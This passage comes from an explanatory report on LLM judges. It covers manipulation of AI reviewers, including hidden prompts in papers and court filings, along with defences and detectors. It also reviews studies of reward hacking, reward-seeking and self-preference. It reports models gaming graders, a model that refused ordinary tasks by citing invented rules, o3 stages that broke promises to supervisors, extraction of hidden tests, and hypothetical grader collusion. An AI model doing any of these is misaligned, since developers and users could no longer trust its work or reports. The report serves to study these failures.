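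All five judges gave higher marks to longer answers and to italics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. Edits tuned to one judge often failed on another, which would limit a developer who didn't know which model would be grading.

That limit may not hold for rewording in general. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded the abstracts of scientific papers without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. Ratings rose by 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest version of the attack succeeded on about 38% of papers, and each paper took about five minutes and cost about $1. The success rate was over 50% among papers that the AI reviewer had first recommended rejecting. Some of that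 difference is expected, because a low rating has more room to rise, and one that was low by chance will tend to rise on a second reading.

Gal's study provides the most direct evidence on models in use in 2026, but that evidence covers only the smaller, cheaper models in their families. None of these manipulation studies tested a full-sized 2026 model, so it is still unknown how much wording can change the grades that the strongest current judges give.

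### Hidden instructions in papers and court filings

Some authors have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* because it contained instructions telling an AI reviewer to write a positive report. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that the publisher said the text breached its editorial policies. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that the authors confirmed inserting the concealed instructions. Such text can therefore get past a journal's checks, but the case isn't evidence that an AI system reviewed the paper or that the instructions affected its acceptance.

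The same problem has come up in court. In August 2026 the technology site Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI tools in court filings, and hid more after being caught. Lawyers who had tested this kind of text found that some AI models quickly pointed it out and others did not.

Invisible text is fairly easy to detect, since a program can compare what a file contains with what the page displays. Gal's reworded abstracts contain no invisible text, and the rewording is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

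### What the defences achieve

The easiest defence is a better grading prompt, but its effect is hard to predict. In RobustJudge, one attack never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B under the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, but succeeded 73% of the time under a prompt from Google. The same attack succeeded 96% of the time against Mistral-7B under the Arena-Hard prompt. Li and colleagues also used an automated search to build a prompt meant to resist attacks better. Averaged over three attacks, it did better than the best standard prompt on two of four judges, tied on a third, and did slightly worse on the fourth.

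Warnings and other changes to the judge's prompt help less. Li and colleagues tried putting delimiters around the submission, repeating the task after it, and warning the judge about manipulation. Attacks still succeeded 61% to 63% of the time, about the same as with no defence. Hwang and colleagues found that prompts written to counter persuasion removed only part of its effect.

Leaving the question out of the prompt and giving the judge only the reply and the reference answer was far more effective against near-empty replies. On grade-school arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for these replies fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the question itself and approving its own solution. The remedy is limited to questions that can be graded from the reference answer alone. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only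 from 62% to 50%.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower the average acceptance rate. The rate fell from 67% to 51% for the 72B model but rose from 13% to 40% for the 7B model.

Detectors are meant to catch manipulated text before it reaches the judge. A common kind measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model, because manipulated text is expected to contain odd phrases. Raina and colleagues reported F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82 for this method. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are right. Half of their test texts were manipulated, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67, and the results on summaries were barely above that. A perplexity filter also failed to stop the null model's handwritten text, which had no higher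 perplexity than some of GPT-4's normal output. In RobustJudge, two perplexity filters were right 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A language model asked to look for manipulation did better, at 66%. But it flagged only 13% of the texts from one method that rewrites answers fluently, so it would probably miss much of the subtler rewording too.

Li and colleagues also tried splitting words into unusual fragments before the judge processes them, which disrupts attacks that depend on exact wording. This lowered the attacks' average success rate from about 60% to 17%, but the stacked attack still succeeded every time. Splitting words can make honest answers harder for the judge to process.

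Retraining the judge gave the clearest success. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained 7B judge accepted 0.1% of near-empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's, with a kappa of 0.90. Much of the improvement came from specialised training in general rather than from the added fragments, since an earlier judge trained on the 160,000 examples alone already averaged 1.1%, though its worst case was 11.5%. The tests covered only near-empty replies, so they don't show how the retrained judge would respond to persuasion or a change of style.

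Style control adjusts scores after the judge has assigned them. It estimates how much surface features such as length and headings contribute to each score, then subtracts that amount. It left the scores of BITE's edited answers almost unchanged. This may be partly because an invented citation or a claimed endorsement barely changes an answer's length or headings. A correction can even help the manipulator. AlpacaEval's length adjustment, meant to stop models from gaining an advantage through long answers, raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its constant reply was short.

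Defences that stop every known attack may still fail against a new combination. Li and colleagues tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba, which gave an irrelevant text 2 out of 10. Seven standard manipulations did not change the score, but it rose to 8 when they joined an optimised text to a long run of filler. They reported the flaw to Alibaba before publishing.

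## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its grader

Researchers deliberately built most of the known manipulations of LLM judges, but a model can also learn them through ordinary training. Over thousands of rounds, reinforcement learning effectively searches for answers that the grader accepts. Some of these answers are correct, and others are accepted errors, which pass the grader but fail the intended task.

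The medical grader accepts 20% of wrong answers overall. Suppose four in five wrong answers are plain, and the grader accepts 10% of those, while the rest are long and confident, and it accepts 60% of those. If the developer trains the model against this grader, long and confident errors earn more reward and become more common. Once all the wrong answers are of that kind, the grader accepts 60% of them, and a model that still gets only 40% of the questions right scores 74% instead of 50%. The grader hasn't changed, but its agreement with the doctors has dropped from 86% to 62%. Correcting the score with the old error rates gives 72% instead of the true 40%, because those rates describe the earlier mix of wrong answers.

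### True quality rises, then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both reward models. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell with overoptimisation, which means training past the gold reward's peak.

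Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. Two simple formulas fitted the curves:

- Picking the answer with the best proxy score out of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the first formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting level when d is 10. Larger proxies generally allowed more improvement before the decline. A developer who sees only the proxy's score can't locate the peak, because that score keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall.

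### Training on a rubric

Many developers now train models against rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether this prevents overoptimisation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. An LLM verifier decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the share of the rubric's points it earned. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which were used in training, graded the same answers on the same criteria.

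Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the point-weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Field | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
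| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak verifier's 83% agreement is close to the 85% that made LLM judges popular. That figure was measured on the untrained model's answers and counts every criterion, including the many that are easy to grade. The last column covers only criteria the model had just begun to get credit for, and by the end of training about two thirds of that credit was undeserved. The real share may be higher, since one vote from the panel was enough to count a credit as deserved. Medical runs with larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same rise of about 25 points.

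Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, also diverged. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as when a rubric asks for a drug and its dose and the answer names only the drug. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer did not say. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, so a better verifier seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

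The strong verifier solved only part of the problem. When the panel of three models used the rubric to compare answers from before and after the medical training, it preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

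The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking that claims are true or that unwanted content is absent. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer about chest pain, but can't list every false or irrelevant sentence a model might add. The model can therefore earn points by adding material. During training, the share of "contains this" criteria it met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining with a rebalanced rubric.

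The verdict without the rubric also comes from language models, and no doctor confirmed it. It is somewhat more credible because LLM judges usually favour longer answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones. The HealthBench gains are weaker evidence of real improvement than they look, because 76% of that benchmark's weight also rewards answers for including content. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the exact figures.

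They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel of frontier models. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. This difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs it closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak verifier, it would have signaled that training should stop partway through, while the training reward was still climbing. It can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how close the model has come to satisfying the rubric.

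### Training against a judge that reasons

A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it gives a score, and such judges are usually more accurate on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they are also better to train against. The researchers borrowed the design of Gao and colleagues, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They used its scores for answers, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges, some that reasoned and some that gave a score directly. They then trained three small language models against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

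The judges that scored directly failed in the way Gao and colleagues had described. Most of the models trained against them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Models trained against reasoning judges kept improving by the gold standard as well, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast. Accuracy on a fixed test set would not have predicted which judges led to high gold scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the gold standard, or 0.90 when given a rubric, and models learned to exploit it in both cases. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an alpha of only 0.86, yet the models trained against it earned high gold scores.

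When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model based on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, cited an invented rule that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected combined an unnecessary refusal, text designed to look like part of the grading instructions, and a flattering self-assessment. The grading prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this exact pattern did not stop gpt-oss-120b from giving high scores.

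The pattern also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model scored 89.6%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. Another version, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Fixed phrases have had little effect on pairwise judges in other studies, but comparison seems to give much less protection once a model can train against the judge.

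The reasoning judges learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and reasoning judges trained without it were exploited in the usual way. The first group may have copied the larger model's blind spots too, so that whatever misled the small judge also misled the gold standard. That would not explain the success with GPT-4.1, which suggests that many judges share some weaknesses.

Only the Llama-based model did this well on the benchmark, and the judges it misled date from 2025. Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in studies that use a stronger model as the reference, including the one by Mahmoud and colleagues. Every number available to Liu and colleagues showed a large improvement, and they found the problem only by reading the outputs.

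### Which errors training finds

Whether a model exploits its grader depends on the kind of errors the grader makes as well as how often it makes them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders in training and concluded that the kind of error usually matters more.

Random errors mostly slow learning. If a grader accepts 95% of right answers and a random 20% of wrong ones, a right answer is still 75 percentage points more likely to earn a reward. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score, so only this difference, called Youden's J, pushes the model towards right or wrong answers. Training favours right answers as long as J is above zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards.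 But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted.

Errors that a model can trigger at will are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that accepted any answer containing one particular word. The accuracy of a model trained with this grader fell from 86% to less than 1%, because including the word was easier than solving the problem. Another trigger, which worked only half the time, didn't cause this drop because correct answers still earned reward more reliably.

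For a model to learn a trick, it must produce the trick in the first place and the grader must accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a small model wrote 256 answers per step, eight to each of 32 mathematics problems. In one run, 2.13% of the starting model's answers merely asserted their correctness by claiming authority, and the judge accepted 61% of these. The exposure, or number of such answers rewarded per step, was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted 90% of answers that claimed to be correct but left the explanation empty, but these made up only 0.59% of the answers, so their exposure was about 1.4. A developer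 who tested only the judge would have worried more about the empty explanations. The model instead exploited the claim of authority, starting at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a likely range of 44 to 153.

The main experiment had 36 runs, seven judges and 14 known patterns. The model exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 it started with the one that had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. In five of the 12, the first pattern it exploited was neither the most common nor the most often accepted.

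The same experiments show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether models will exploit it in training. One judge was right on 97.9% of a balanced set of ordinary answers, and models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The earlier model it was fine-tuned from was right on 93.3%, and models exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the earlier model. High accuracy is not a danger in itself, since another judge was right on 98.5%, accepted almost none of the patterns, and was never exploited.

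All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores 0.875 above the group's average. If it accepts six, each scores only 0.25 above the average. Training therefore reinforces a trick much more strongly when honest attempts fail than when they also pass. After also adjusting for the spread of scores within each group, Lyu and colleagues found that this effect was about 2.6 times as strong on their hard problems as on their easy ones. A flawed grader thus does the most harm on hard problems, which developers have good reason to use because models learn little from easy ones.

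Blocking a known trick delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the model had been exploiting, and the model began exploiting another one 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first, and a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it later in training.

These results depend on patterns that Lyu and colleagues deliberately added to the model's fine-tuning data. The base model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without the added examples it exploited nothing within 300 steps. The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Six further runs used only two patterns, at 3% to 4% of the data, and exposure again correctly predicted the winner every time. The model had just 1.5 billion parameters. A larger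 one might find patterns that nobody has listed, so nobody could calculate their exposure in advance.

### Errors that do little damage

Programming tests are a useful comparison because they can accept wrong programs even though no language model grader is there to be misled. Test suites can have bugs, but one that works exactly as written may still check too little. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what happens when a model trains on such a suite. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

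Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, for one set and from about 105 additional tests per task for the other. Everything else was the same, including the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B), the 400 training steps and the five random seeds.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward, but on new tasks they scored 0.2 points lower than the models trained on the stricter tests. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The new tasks were also scored with the additional tests, which if anything favoured the models that had trained on tests of that kind. Training on the weak tests therefore did little harm, but an 8.4-point error in a benchmark score is serious,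 because it would have made the model look much better than it was.

Several findings suggest why. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the additional tests did not grow during training, even in a preregistered extension to 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Each mistake passed because of gaps in one task's tests and was no use on other tasks. When the tests accepted a right program and a wrong one from the same group, training reinforced both equally, so it did not steer the model toward the wrong one.

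This also explains the contrast with rubrics. Adding more content earns points on almost any rubric that mainly rewards what a response includes, so a model that learns to do this on one such rubric can do it on others.

The additional tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The interval is 36% to 61% because the errors cluster in certain tasks. The other programs had failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits, or remained unresolved. The share was 69% in an earlier version of the audit and fell as Zhang revised the rules for what counted as a real error. In two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

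Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This check predicted which tasks would produce the most false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the others. The check requires a second, better test suite because the training log contains only the results of the first, which aren't enough to identify the accepted programs that were wrong.

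The reassuring result covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, simple tasks and short training. An exploratory analysis found that performance on new tasks with weak tests improved by 1.6 points less after training on the original suite. Five tasks accounted for most of that difference, and it did not replicate cleanly in the other two models.

### Whether models learn to seek reward

A model might learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can exploit a flawed test out of habit, without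 representing the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer give the same answers. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore created a conflict between the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned that the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the leadership. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such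 prompts as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, while results on the other two were mixed. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

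They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then complete a task that required the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The late model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader would reward this and the company would object. This was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so this belief did not make it dishonest, but the opposite belief made it keep its promise. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

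For a safety test, this is a more serious problem than a few undeserved points. If the late model had believed that the test rewarded honesty, it would have looked honest, and its score would have been weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects the grader to reward something else.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the user or the leadership, then tried to identify which one each model had been trained to please. This worked for all three on simple Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader far more than the original did, with a gap of 86 percentage points compared with 33. For Kimi K2.5,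 the gap grew only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The figures don't describe the version of o3 that customers used. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents may change more than one belief. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding no reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret. More capable models might also notice that someone had planted the belief.

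Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. They also cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Neither finding measures reward-seeking directly, because a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it and can cheat on a test for other reasons.

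Reward-seeking may spread because working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any kind of task, while a specialised skill helps on only one. If training includes 1,000 rewarded answers on one kind of task, a specialised skill and a reward-seeking habit could each be reinforced 1,000 times. If the same answers are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised skill is reinforced only ten times, but the reward-seeking habit could still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, analyses a toy mathematical model of this idea. In it, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

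If real training behaves like the toy model, that is worrying, because developers often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks. But arithmetic and careful reading also help on many tasks, so variety alone doesn't determine which general habits a model learns. The model's motive may also be something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The o3 experiment was not designed to distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

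## Whether the grader is independent of the model it grades

A grader can also give undeserved marks to a model that never trained against it, if the two are related. The developer in the medical case might have graded the answers with a second copy of the same model, an older version, or another company's model that learned from much of the same text. Five different things can then go wrong, and people often confuse them:

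- Self-preference: a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.
- Family preference: a judge does the same for related models, such as a smaller model from the same developer.
- Preference leakage: a judge favours a model that trained on data the judge generated. The two may come from different companies.
- Correlated error: two models make the same mistakes more often than their individual accuracy and the difficulty of the questions would predict. Neither has to favour the other.
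- Collusion: a grader and a graded model act toward a shared end against the purpose of the grading.

Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. One copy of a model wrongly answers that they are, and a second copy, with no communication between them, marks the answer correct. Their identical weights are enough to explain the shared mistake, so this is correlated error. A tester can check for self-preference by having an unrelated model write the same false claim in its own words. If the second copy accepts that version just as readily, it wasn't favouring its own model's output. This isn't preference leakage either, because neither copy trained on the other's output.

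The lack of communication doesn't rule out collusion, because two copies with the same aim could both act on it independently. A better sign is whether the verdict depends on the stakes. A grader that is simply wrong about the two drugs will accept the answer whatever happens to the other copy, but a grader protecting that copy would be more lenient when a low mark would lead to its removal. Without signs of such leniency, a shared mistake is the simpler explanation. Doctors who review a sample of verdicts can find a shared mistake and correct for it, but leniency that depends on the stakes might not appear in a low-stakes trial.

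A second judge is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the first, as the earlier example of five judges showed. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. That rises to 10% if they always err together.

The same applies to a grader and the model it grades. The medical grader accepts 120 of the 600 wrong answers. A grader related to the model might share the misconceptions behind another 90 and accept those too, which would raise the score from 50% to 59% with no change in the model.

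### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may rank its own answers first because they are the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all the answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the eight judges together also put Opus first 69% of the time, so quality explains much of that figure. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. To measure self-preference, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge they are testing.

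Human ratings can provide one. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models. Three trained people rated each answer, and the same nine models acted as judges. The researchers then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the answer is the judge's own) + d (if a related model wrote it)

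Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely the judge follows the human raters, c is self-preference and d is family preference. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, and the human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower, mainly on faithfulness to a source text. The effects were small, but the models' average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 could determine which of two leading models ranked first.

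The equation assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges favor the same qualities in an answer as people do. If a judge favors long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, its preference for length will look like self-preference. Adding a term for length barely changed the results, but a preference for other features of style could also be mistaken for self-preference.

Other models can replace human raters at lower cost. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate three outside models give them. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated them. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's, which favored Qwen's answers 50.0%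 of the time, would have suggested self-preference instead.

Chen and colleagues also found that larger models were less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, and the 14B version by 2.1. But much of the 0.5B model's figure could come from poor judging rather than a preference for its own answers. A judge that picked winners at random would award a very weak model half the wins, far more than it deserves.

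*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated judges' preference for models from their own family by holding the graded model fixed and changing the judge. The study used four families of open models from 2024, and no judge graded its own answers. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi a bias of about zero, but these figures closely followed how good the models were, with a correlation of 0.95.

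The corrected calculation compares a model family's win rate under its own judge with its win rate under the other three judges. Counting ties as half a win, Yi won 49.7% of its comparisons under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others, an advantage of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's advantage was also 7.6 points, Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's 3.4. For scale, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was about one point.

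Swapping the order of two answers changed these judges' choice of winner 55% of the time. Awuni and colleagues counted such pairs as ties. This removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs, so the true advantages may be larger.

The medical study applies a similar method to models from 2026. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the difference is two places. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. With eight answers, only about an eighth of this difference is mechanical, arising because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down.

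The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Terra second at 2.22. The two largest biases are a concern for medical research because both came from OpenAI models, the most common judges in that field. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Terra ranked its own answers far higher than the outside judges did, but gave them lower marks out of five, probably because it generally marks strictly. Someone comparing only the marks would have concluded that Terra was biased against its own answers.

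The medical results show that each judge's ranking favors its own answers. They don't show that the outside judges are right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out. The study also can't separate self-preference from family preference, since each family had only two models and the family average includes the judge's own answers.

### Why hiding names does little

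Hiding the models' names from the judges did not reduce bias when Ansari and colleagues tested it. The judges ranked the answers to 200 questions with and without names, and their average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the grading criteria didn't help either. On a sample of 100 questions, judges that ranked on overall quality alone had an average bias of 1.26 places.

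Judges may instead be responding to familiar writing. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that judges assigned to each word fragment in an answer. It was about twice as high for text from the judge's own family as for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, because the features that make an answer predictable to a judge might also make it better in ways the study's quality controls missed.

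Changing the style gives more direct evidence. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. But rewriting every answer before grading is a drastic remedy, because the rewriting model can introduce or remove errors, and the score then applies to text that the graded model didn't write.

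Preference leakage is harder for an outsider to check, because it depends on the graded model's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues introduced the term in research on models trained on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. As Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) summarise the result in *CoEval*, scores rise when the judge is the model that produced the data, or shares its lineage or vendor. A reader of the medical press release couldn't rule this out without knowing which models generated the training data.

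### Errors that unrelated models share

Models can also share mistakes without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), compared more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Awuni and colleagues, found that judges favour models that behave like them.

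Most models fail hard questions, so agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove dependence. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, adjusted for difficulty. For each pair among 18 models, they estimated a question's difficulty from the other 16, predicted how often the pair should fail together, and subtracted that rate from the actual one. If two models each fail 10% of questions at a given difficulty, they should both fail 1% by chance, so a joint failure rate of 4% would be an excess of three percentage points. They gave easy questions more weight because a joint failure there is more surprising. A second measure counted how often a pair chose the same wrong option.

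Both measures showed dependence between models in the same family and between models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kuai and colleagues then used three models as judges on a separate set of questions. The more a judge's errors overlapped with those of the model it graded, the less reliable the judge tended to be when it accepted that model's answers. The rank correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a mathematics test.

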